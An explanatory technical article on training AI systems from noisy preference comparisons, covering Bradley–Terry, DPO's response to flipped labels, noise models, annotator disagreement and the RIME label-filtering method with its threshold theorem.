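# Robust preference alignment: how RIME, R3M-DPO and related methods handle noisy comparisons, and where their guarantees stop

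## How a model learns from comparisons, and what a wrong label does

Robust preference alignment is the study of how to train AI systems on comparisons when some of the comparisons are labelled wrongly. Developers of chatbots and simulated robots often cannot write down a formula for good behaviour, so they collect judgements. A person, or increasingly another AI model, labels one of two responses as better, and training makes the system more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Judges misread, lose attention and click the wrong button, but ordinary training treats every label as correct. Robust methods change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. They all face the difficulty that a label that looks wrong may actually reflect a close call or a judge with different tastes.

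### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, or two stretches of a robot's behaviour, and a label for the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks using human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

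A label only ranks one response above another. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response marked better need not be correct. Both answers to an arithmetic question can be wrong, and a model can still learn from a label that picks the less wrong one. A label is therefore wrong when it reverses the comparison, regardless of how good either response is.

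To turn labels into something a network can learn, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward option has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

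Under Bradley–Terry, some labels disagree even when none is an error. At a reward difference of 1, for example, 27% of labels favour the response with the lower reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons can never determine that constant.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference pairs. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

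−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where "chosen" is the response that the label favours. Minimising the average of this loss is the same as making the recorded labels as probable as possible. A pair that the network scores in the labelled order by a difference of 2 costs 0.13. The same difference in the opposite order costs 2.13.

### Two routes from comparisons to behaviour

The older method has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make the system produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For language models, the second stage includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before preference training. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's.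 A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference. Without the penalty, the new model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training and scores inaccurately.

The newer route is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It skips the separate reward model, and the derivation is short. For any reward r, the best policy (the language model viewed as a rule for choosing responses) under the penalised objective has a known form:

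π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the margin:

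m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m). The margin m measures how much more the chosen response's log-probability has risen during training than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. A separate reward model has a loss of the same form, with r(chosen) − r(rejected) as the margin, so the same analysis of a wrong label applies to both methods.

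According to Lambert, DPO and its variants performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple. Most popular datasets for this kind of training now contain labels from AI models rather than people.

### The pull of a wrong label

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, nudges the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The size of the nudge from one pair depends on the slope of the loss at its current margin. Since the derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m), the DPO gradient for one pair is

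−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−m), called the "pull" here, sets its strength. The pull is near 0 when the model already favours the chosen response by a wide margin, and near 1 when it favours the rejected response by a wide margin.

Giving more weight to pairs the model still gets wrong makes sense when the labels are correct. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting can make the language model degenerate. But the weighting works against training when a label is flipped, meaning that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Suppose A is the better response and the model already scores it above B. The pair's margin is positive if the label is correct, and flipping the label makes it negative by the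 same amount.

| Model's score for A minus its score for B | Pull of a correct pair | Pull of a flipped pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |

The gradient from a wrong label is exactly e^m times as large as the gradient from a right one, where m is the correct pair's margin. This ratio grows as the model improves.

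Suppose many comparisons of this kind share one margin m, and their labels are flipped at a rate ε of 10%. The correct pairs push the margin up with total strength 0.9 · σ(−m), and the flipped pairs push it down with total strength 0.1 · σ(m). The two balance when e^m = 0.9 / 0.1, or m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With clean labels, no pairs push the margin down, so it would keep growing, but ever more slowly.

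At the balance point, the model predicts that A wins 90% of the time, which matches the labels. A still ranks above B, but the wrong labels have shrunk the margin between their scores. A population in which nine people in ten sincerely prefer A would produce the same labels and the same margin of 2.2, with no wrong labels. The field's central difficulty is hard to escape because there is no way to tell these two cases apart from the labels alone.

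Christiano and colleagues already allowed for wrong labels. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better. Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so on the clearest cases their model gives a wrong label a probability of about 5%. Plain Bradley–Terry gives it 0.2% at a reward difference of 6. Allowing for random answers reduces the pull of a label that contradicts a difference of 6 from 0.998 to about 0.04, because such a label is no longer so improbable under the model.

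Flips at a steady rate leave the ranking intact in theory, but in practice the harm depends on how many there are. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found DPO fairly robust in some settings, but its performance dropped significantly at high flip rates. *PaTaRM* (2025), which proposes a rival kind of reward model, reports that when a Bradley–Terry reward model was retrained on data with randomly flipped labels, its peak performance declined steadily, eventually to the level of chance. This happens partly because real datasets are finite, so flips do not average out neatly. A large network also has enough parameters to give individual pairs their own margins instead of one shared margin, so it can fit the wrong labels one by one.

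### Why consistent patterns tend to come first

Fitting labels one by one is called memorisation, and it often happens late in training. Several robust methods depend on this delay, because they use the model's own scores from early in training to identify labels that may be wrong.

The evidence comes mostly from image classification. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starts for a single pass over the data (*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, 2017). On real data, the networks classified many examples correctly in run after run and consistently got others wrong, which suggests that some examples fit simple shared patterns and others do not. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the networks classified them correctly. Arpit and colleagues concluded that deep networks learn simple patterns before they memorise.

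Liu, Razavian and colleagues observed the two phases directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020). They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it reproduced the wrong labels.

Their explanation also applies to pulls. A DPO run normally starts from the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pull is 0.5. If 10% of labels are flipped, the correct pairs supply 90% of the total pull, and the shared direction of training is right. Once the model scores the better response 2 higher, each correct pair's pull has shrunk to 0.119 and each flipped pair's has grown to 0.881, so the flipped pairs supply about 45% of the total. The two groups then nearly cancel along the shared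 direction, and the remaining pull goes into details that distinguish individual examples.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with two clusters of points. They replace a share Δ of the labels with random ones, each class being equally likely, so the flip rate is Δ/2. The clusters must be tight enough, and the ratio of features to examples must lie between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 as both numbers grow without limit. Then, with probability approaching one, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples first improves, the gradient weights of the correct examples shrink while those of the wrong ones grow, and the classifier finally memorises every wrong label. Learning a reward that is linear in fixed features is a very similar problem, but real preference data may not form two tight clusters.

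Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face with 113 hours) with random wrong answers mixed in. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones, as did a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These runs computed each update from the entire training set, whereas language model training uses small batches, so the result may not transfer to language models.

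Human mistakes are a more practical worry because they are not random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real annotators' errors on CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors at the same rate, and found that networks memorised the human errors more easily. People tend to err on ambiguous or misleading images, so their errors have a pattern that a network can learn.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets. To measure memorisation, they compared the probability the model gave each recorded preference when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. The models memorised easy pairs, where users had a strong preference, more than hard, contested ones. They also learned shortcuts, such as the writing style of whichever chatbot usually won, and memorised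 the cases where that chatbot lost. The study did not inject wrong labels, so it does not directly test early learning. But it suggests that any method that treats low-probability labels as suspect could mistake a sincere vote for a usually weaker chatbot as an error.

Common practice already limits memorisation. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for only one epoch, a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from Cohere, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward-model performance on a second epoch over the same data. A single pass gives wrong labels less time to influence the model, but doesn't remove their influence.

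### Three things a method can promise

"Robust" can mean several things, and a method that delivers one may not deliver the others.

The most practical guarantee is that the trained policy behaves well despite the wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues measure this by the gap in true expected reward between the learned policy and the optimal one. This gap can be small even if the scores behind the policy are somewhat off, as long as they rank the right responses highest.

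Recovering the correct reward is harder than recovering the correct order. At best, a method can recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, but distorted differences between rewards do matter. With 10% of labels flipped at random, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns a difference of 0.78 where the true difference is 1, and 2.1 where it is 5. The order stays the same, but large differences shrink far more than small ones. A robot that adds up rewards over many steps can then choose a sequence of actions with a lower true total, and a language model trained with a KL penalty will stay closer to its reference model than it should.

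The third promise a method could make is to identify the wrong labels. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, aim for this so that developers can clean datasets and evaluate annotators. It is the hardest of the three promises to keep, because even a perfect reward would not be enough to tell which labels are wrong. Suppose the true reward difference between two responses is 1, Bradley–Terry holds exactly and 10% of labels are flipped at random. About 32% of labels then favour the lower-reward response, but only 23% of those are flips, and the rest reflect what the annotator preferred. At a difference of 4, flips make up 86% of the contrary labels. A list of contrary labels would therefore mostly contain flips when the reward difference is large, but not when it is small.

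## What counts as a noisy preference

Researchers call a label noisy for several reasons, only some of which mean the label is wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. Its simulations use a large reward model as the ground truth. People running real annotation projects have no such model, so they cannot check a surprising label directly.

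### Kinds of noise

In the definitions below, response A has a higher true reward than response B, d is the difference between the two rewards, and a contrary label is one that favours B.

The simplest noise flips each label at random with the same probability ε. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call such data ε-mislabelled. Some papers flip perfect labels, which always favour A, while others flip labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. At d = 1 and a 20% flip rate, 20% of the perfect labels end up contrary, compared with 36% of the Bradley–Terry labels, so two papers that both report "20% noise" may have trained on quite different data.

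When two responses are close in quality, a judge can prefer the worse one without making a mistake. In this model, a label favours A with probability σ(d/τ), where d is A's reward minus B's and the temperature τ sets how erratic the judges are. Setting τ = 1 gives plain Bradley–Terry. Calling this noise is a little misleading, because a reward model given enough labels learns d/τ for every pair, so every difference is divided by the same factor. For a language model trained with a KL penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by τ. Random flips instead shrink large differences the most.

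| Source of contrary labels | Share at d = 0.5 | Share at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips of perfect labels, 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bradley–Terry randomness, τ = 1 | 38% | 2% |
| Bradley–Terry randomness, τ = 3 | 46% | 21% |
| Bradley–Terry randomness (τ = 1), then 10% flips | 40% | 11% |

Gao and colleagues also include a variant for labels from an imperfect reward model. They add a normally distributed error to each response's true score and label the response with the higher total as preferred. These labels, too, are wrong mostly when the true scores are close.

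Errors on clear cases have the opposite pattern. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, simulate them by flipping the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences in each training batch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary training with 6.25% of labels flipped reached 94% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. At their harshest setting, which by their formula flips a quarter of the labels, it reached 9%. Gao and colleagues had compared random flips, Bradley–Terry randomness and Gaussian errors at equal rates on language tasks and found no significant difference in harm. They concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. But none of their three types is concentrated on the clearest pairs, so that conclusion probably doesn't extend to errors on clear cases.

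Short-sighted labels come from judges who give the most weight to the end of a clip. A reward k steps before the end counts γ^k times as much as the final reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps before the end has about 12% of the final reward's weight. A judge who mislabels a pair for this reason will mislabel it every time, so asking again does not help.

Short-sightedness is a special case of label flips whose probability depends on the pair being compared. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone skews how many factual errors people notice. AI judges have similar weaknesses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked three language models to compare pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and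 Claude-v1 in 24%. Randomising the order turns position bias into something closer to random noise, but this doesn't work for tone, which is part of the response itself. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models human error as random noise that averages out, and the bias of AI judges as a function of the input that more data will not cancel. The finding on assertiveness suggests that human labels also contain input-dependent bias.

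A deliberate attacker can reverse up to s of the n labels and chooses which ones. The harm depends more on which labels the attacker reverses than on how many. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, an attacker limited to 1% of the labels could reverse every comparison about hate speech.

Honest disagreement involves no error. Each annotator labels faithfully according to their own reward function, but no single reward function fits everyone's labels, as when some people want a short answer and others a thorough one. A flip rate has no clear meaning here, because there is no shared true label to flip.

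### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Researchers who train robots from preferences mostly test their methods on simulated annotators, since real ones are slow and expensive. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a widely used set of them for a benchmark with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. A program that knows the true reward of each clip applies four steps:

1. If both clips fall below a minimum total reward, discard the question.
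2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, draw a preference from a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature and short-sightedness γ.
4. Reverse that preference with probability ε.

Each teacher departs from a perfect judge, called Oracle, in one respect.

| Teacher | Departure from Oracle | Wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | Bradley–Terry randomness | Yes, mostly on close calls |
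| Mistake | Flips 10% of labels | Yes, on any pair |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Yes, when the end of a clip is misleading |
| Equal | Records ties | No |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor | No |

Lee and colleagues trained two standard algorithms with these teachers. Both algorithms often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip worked better than Oracle. Equal and Skip are therefore poor tests of robustness, although papers often list them as kinds of noise.

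In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose Mistake as their noise model because it did so much damage, and reasoned that a solution to a hard case should adapt to easier ones. This overlooks that, before any flip, the label in Mistake always favours the clip with the higher reward, even when the difference is tiny. Every label that favours the lower-reward clip is therefore a flip, so a filter tested on Mistake never has to distinguish flips from close calls.

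Gao and colleagues argue that Myopic, Skip and Equal suit text badly. Readers don't usually judge a text by its last part, and annotation projects for text usually don't allow ties. But forcing annotators to choose also creates noise. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a popular dataset of human preferences about a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness. In some pairs, both responses gave harmful advice, or both were wrong or irrelevant. The original annotators couldn't reject both, so they had to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

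### What a 70% majority can mean

Suppose that 70% of the labels on a pair favour A. Let p be the share that would favour A if nobody's label flipped. With a flip rate of ε, the observed share is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that a DPO model at its optimum on data with flipped labels learns q, the preference probability after flipping, instead of p, the probability before it. If ε is the flip rate, then p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). For q = 70%, every flip rate from 0 to 30% gives a valid probability for p.

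| Flip rate ε | True preference for A | Implied reward difference | Share of labels for B that are flips of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.61 | 56% |
| 25% | 90% | 2.20 | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | infinite | 100% |

For example, if the true preference for A is 90% and the flip rate is 25%, the probability of a label for A is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. More labels on this pair would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they wouldn't show which row is correct. A is preferred in every row, and the majority's choice is reliable whenever the flip rate is below one half. But the labels don't determine how strong the preference is or how many of the labels for B are suspect. In many datasets, even q is unknown. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that a pair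 with one label provides a single draw from an unknown probability.

Extra information can show which row is correct. If the developer knows the flip rate, the formula gives p, but assuming a rate of 20% when it is really 25% lowers the answer from 90% to 83%. Developers can use trusted labels to estimate the rate. If careful experts favour A 90% of the time on pairs where ordinary annotators do so 70% of the time, the implied flip rate is (0.9 − 0.7) / (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 25%. This assumes that the experts have the same tastes as the annotators, which is often doubtful.

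Comparing several pairs can also help distinguish flipped labels from weak preferences. Say 70% of labels favour A over B, and 70% favour B over C. If there are no flips, the two Bradley–Terry reward differences add up to 1.69, and 84% of labels should favour A over C. If the flip rate is 25%, the true differences are larger, but no majority can exceed 75%, and only 74% of labels should favour A over C. We can therefore use the third comparison to distinguish the two explanations, provided that a single reward function and a single flip rate govern all three pairs. Bukharin and colleagues instead assume that corrupted labels are rare and rewards stay within fixed bounds.

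If researchers know who each annotator is, they can ask the same person twice. If 70% of people always prefer A and nobody slips, everyone's two answers match. If 90% prefer A and each answer has a 25% chance of a slip, the answers match 62.5% of the time. If everyone is undecided and picks A with 70% probability each time, they match 58% of the time. Repeating the question therefore reveals fixed tastes well, but separates slips from indecision much less reliably. It also misses any mistake that a person makes both times, such as trusting a confident tone.

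### How often people disagree, and why

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six chatbots to 80 questions. When two labellers both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

A 19% disagreement rate can come from a lower error rate. Two people with identical tastes who each err independently 11% of the time will disagree in about 19% of cases, because either of them can be wrong. Many disagreements also aren't errors. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So perhaps a third of these choices were slips or weak preferences, although some labellers may have deferred to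 a fluent explanation.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. The researchers used the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then coded the reasons for disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, often giving several reasons for one pair.

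| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The general finding is convincing, but the study could not measure those mistakes. Its category "Errors in a response" covers flaws in the chatbot's text, which one annotator may have missed or another considered minor. There is no category for an annotator clicking the wrong button. If that happened on a pair with one long and one short answer,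 a coder would probably have attributed the disagreement to a preference about length.

Yeh and colleagues reached a similar result for Anthropic-HH. Of the samples on which their own annotators agreed least, they attributed 28% to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. The remaining 6% covers everything else, including plain mislabelling. However, they did find clear mistakes in the dataset. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games asked for other activities for a date, and the original annotator preferred a response that offered only more board games.

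Better training and clearer instructions change how much annotators agree, but they don't show whose judgment is right. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs, with "same" as a third option. The trained group matched GPT-4 in 64% of cases and the public in 44%. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of professional experts checked whether chatbot responses met explicit written criteria. Their Cohen's κ was only 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

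Preferences also depend on how annotators are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that preferences inferred from rating responses one at a time disagree with those from ranking them side by side up to 60% of the time. This is partly because many responses receive the same rating, so a pair with tied ratings can still have a winner when ranked.

### Where "20% to 40% noise" comes from

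Papers on robust alignment often open by claiming that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. The range comes from a table in which Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work, and every figure is a rate of disagreement.

| What the original studies compared | Reported "noise" |
|---|---|
| One human labeller with another | 19–37% |
| An AI judge with human labels, on five datasets | 15% to about 41% |
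| A reward model with human labels, on four datasets | 21–37% |

The human range of 19–37% is how often two labellers disagreed in a study by Zheng and colleagues, who measured 81% agreement without ties and 63% with ties. Neither labeller's choice served as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues attribute the range to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues chose labellers whom they considered more skilled than crowd workers.

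When an AI judge disagrees with a human label, either one may be wrong, or neither. The 22% figure for summaries of Reddit posts comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which an AI labeller with a detailed prompt matched human preferences 78.0% of the time. Agreement rates still carry information about quality. With a simpler prompt, the labeller matched human preferences 76.1% of the time, and in direct comparisons people preferred the summaries of the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

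The reward-model figures are the hardest to interpret as noise. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model contradict even a perfect reward model 27% of the time when the reward difference is 1. The table's 26% for one dataset of Reddit answers could therefore occur even if no labels were wrong.

Later papers dropped these distinctions. Liang and colleagues say that noise levels of 20–40% have been observed among both human and AI annotators, and they cite a similar range to explain why discarding a fifth of the training pairs works well. Im and Li write that Anthropic-HH contains more than 25% noise, citing Yeh and colleagues, who attributed most low-agreement samples to differences in taste and standards.

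How much a robust method can gain depends on the true rate of flipped preferences. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20–30 points when it was above 40%. If real flip rates are closer to 10% than to 40%, noise harms ordinary training much less than paper introductions usually suggest. Nobody has measured the rate of genuine flips well enough to know whether this is the case, and it is just as difficult to tell flips from disagreement when estimating the rate with trained models.

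### Could robust training erase minority views?

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values rather than measurement error. It cites earlier work that found majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Robust training could make this worse, because a reward learned from the majority assigns low probability to sincere minority labels.

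Suppose 80% of annotators sincerely prefer A and 20% prefer B. Ordinary training teaches the model that A wins 80% of the time. A method that treats the labels for B as errors moves that figure towards 100%. Liang and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of one component of their loss, the model gives A a 100% chance of winning whenever the true preference for A is above one half, so a 51% majority has the same effect as unanimity. They keep some of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because softer preferences could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

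Defenders of robust methods can reply that ordinary training already gives minorities very little protection. A DPO model that learns the 80% figure exactly, starting from a reference model equally likely to produce either response, ends up 4^(1/β) times as likely to produce A as B. With β = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, which matches the population. With β = 0.1, the value Liang and colleagues used for dialogue, it is about a million to one. Separate reward models behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority votes from HelpSteer2, where annotators score responses from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and still by 1.34 points when they significantly preferred opposite responses.

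The problem starts with the use of a single reward, but some robust methods add to it by giving less weight to annotators who often disagree with the rest. This reduces a minority's influence even on pairs where the majority is split and the minority's votes would have decided the outcome.

A more constructive approach is to model the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, where a wide spread indicates divided opinion. This raised the AUROC for distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could then have the chatbot ask what the user wants, or apply a deliberate policy to contested requests, instead of defaulting to the larger group's preference.

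Developers who keep annotator identities can also check whose labels a filter removes. Random mistakes should be spread roughly evenly across annotators. If most of the discarded labels about safety or refusals come from one group, the filter is probably removing that group's opinion.

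## RIME: filtering out labels the reward model disbelieves

The most direct defence against wrong labels is to leave them out of training. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, does this for simulated robots. After each batch of labels, it compares every label with the reward model's prediction. It trains on labels that roughly match the prediction, sets aside labels that clearly contradict it, and reverses labels to which the model assigns a probability near zero. This approach, called sample selection, depends on the reward model fitting correct labels before wrong ones.

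### From PEBBLE to RIME

RIME builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm for preference-based reinforcement learning that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021. PEBBLE first pre-trains the robot without human feedback, using an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states the robot has visited. This produces varied behaviour, so annotators later see clips worth comparing.

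In the online phase that follows, the algorithm repeatedly collects labels on pairs of 50-step clips, updates the reward model and trains the policy on the new rewards. The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks. In the RIME experiments, the algorithm selected the pairs on which the three networks' predictions differed most.

PEBBLE's performance can drop when it switches from pre-training to online training. It keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the Q-network, which estimates how much total reward an action will lead to. The new Q-network learns from a reward model trained on a few noisy labels, and its poor estimates undo much of what the policy had learned. Cheng and colleagues saw this drop on two walking tasks with 30% of labels flipped.

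RIME avoids much of this drop with a warm start. During pre-training, the reward model learns to predict the intrinsic reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The policy, Q-network and reward model can then continue into online training. Cheng and colleagues argue that this also improves the filter at first, since a warm-started model contains more information than a randomly initialized one. But that information is about novelty, so at the start of online training the model predicts that annotators will prefer whichever clip shows more unusual states. That is a reasonable guess for a robot that has to learn to walk, but it could mislead the filter on a task that rewards standing still.

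### The two thresholds

RIME uses the KL divergence to measure how badly a label fits the model. For a label that names a winner, this is

D = −ln(probability that the model gives to the recorded label),

which is the same as the cross-entropy loss. A label with a 50% chance under the model has D = 0.69, and a label with a 10% chance has D = 2.30. RIME keeps a label if D is below a lower threshold,

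τ_lower = −ln ρ + αρ + β_t · s_KL,

and reverses it if D is above an upper threshold, τ_upper = 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9. It leaves out labels that fall between the two.

Here ρ is the largest divergence among the pairs used in the previous update, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The last term adds tolerance for unfamiliar clips by multiplying s_KL, the standard deviation of the divergences, by a weight β_t. This weight falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter as training proceeds.

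A divergence above 3 ln 10 means the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001. An average reward difference of only 0.14 per step between the two segments is enough to produce this, because the model sums rewards between −1 and 1 over 50 steps.

The online phase repeats these steps:

1. Collect new labels and add them to the store of all labels so far.
2. Compute τ_lower.
3. Go through the whole store and choose which labels to keep and which to reverse.
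4. Train the reward model on the kept and reversed labels together.
5. Recalculate the reward of all the robot's stored experience.
6. Set ρ to the largest divergence among the pairs just used, then train the policy until the next batch of labels.

RIME stores the labels as annotators gave them, so it can undo an earlier decision to drop or reverse one. Because ρ starts at infinity, the lower threshold is infinite too, and the first round keeps every label. But the upper threshold applies from the start, so as Cheng and colleagues write the algorithm, a label that strongly contradicts the warm-started model enters the first round twice, once as recorded and once reversed.

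### The theorem behind the filter

The lower threshold comes from Theorem 4.1 in the RIME paper. Suppose the model's loss on correctly labelled pairs is never more than ρ. Then every flipped label has a divergence of at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

To prove the bound, let p be the probability that the model gives to the true label. A loss of at most ρ means −ln p ≤ ρ, so p ≥ e^(−ρ). The flipped label gets the remaining probability, 1 − p, which is at most 1 − e^(−ρ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the bound, and a Taylor expansion for small ρ gives the approximation. The ρ/2 term in the approximation is why α is set to 0.5.

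At ρ = 0.1, for example, the model gives every true label a probability of at least 0.905. A flipped label then gets a probability of at most 0.095, so its divergence is at least 2.35. A filter that drops everything at or above 2.35 would remove every flipped label and no correct ones.

The theorem gives a rule for filtering labels but no bound on the final policy's performance. Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the learned reward is wrong by δ on average over the situations a policy encounters, the average error in that policy's estimated long-run value is at most δ/(1 − γ). They use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which makes this bound 100δ. But the paper doesn't bound δ in terms of the flip rate or the filter, so the two theorems together don't guarantee anything about the policy's behaviour.

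### What the theorem needs

The proof applies the assumption about correctly labelled pairs to the flipped pair, so it requires the model to predict the true label of a pair whose recorded label is the opposite. The model can do this while it is learning general patterns, but not after it has memorised the flipped label. If the model gives a flipped label a 90% probability, the divergence is only 0.11 and the filter keeps the label. The filter also keeps wrong labels when annotators make a consistent mistake that the model learns as part of the reward.

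RIME's way of choosing which pairs to label makes this assumption harder to satisfy. It selects pairs on which the three networks disagree, because those labels are the most informative. On those pairs, however, the model's prediction is also least reliable as a check on the label.

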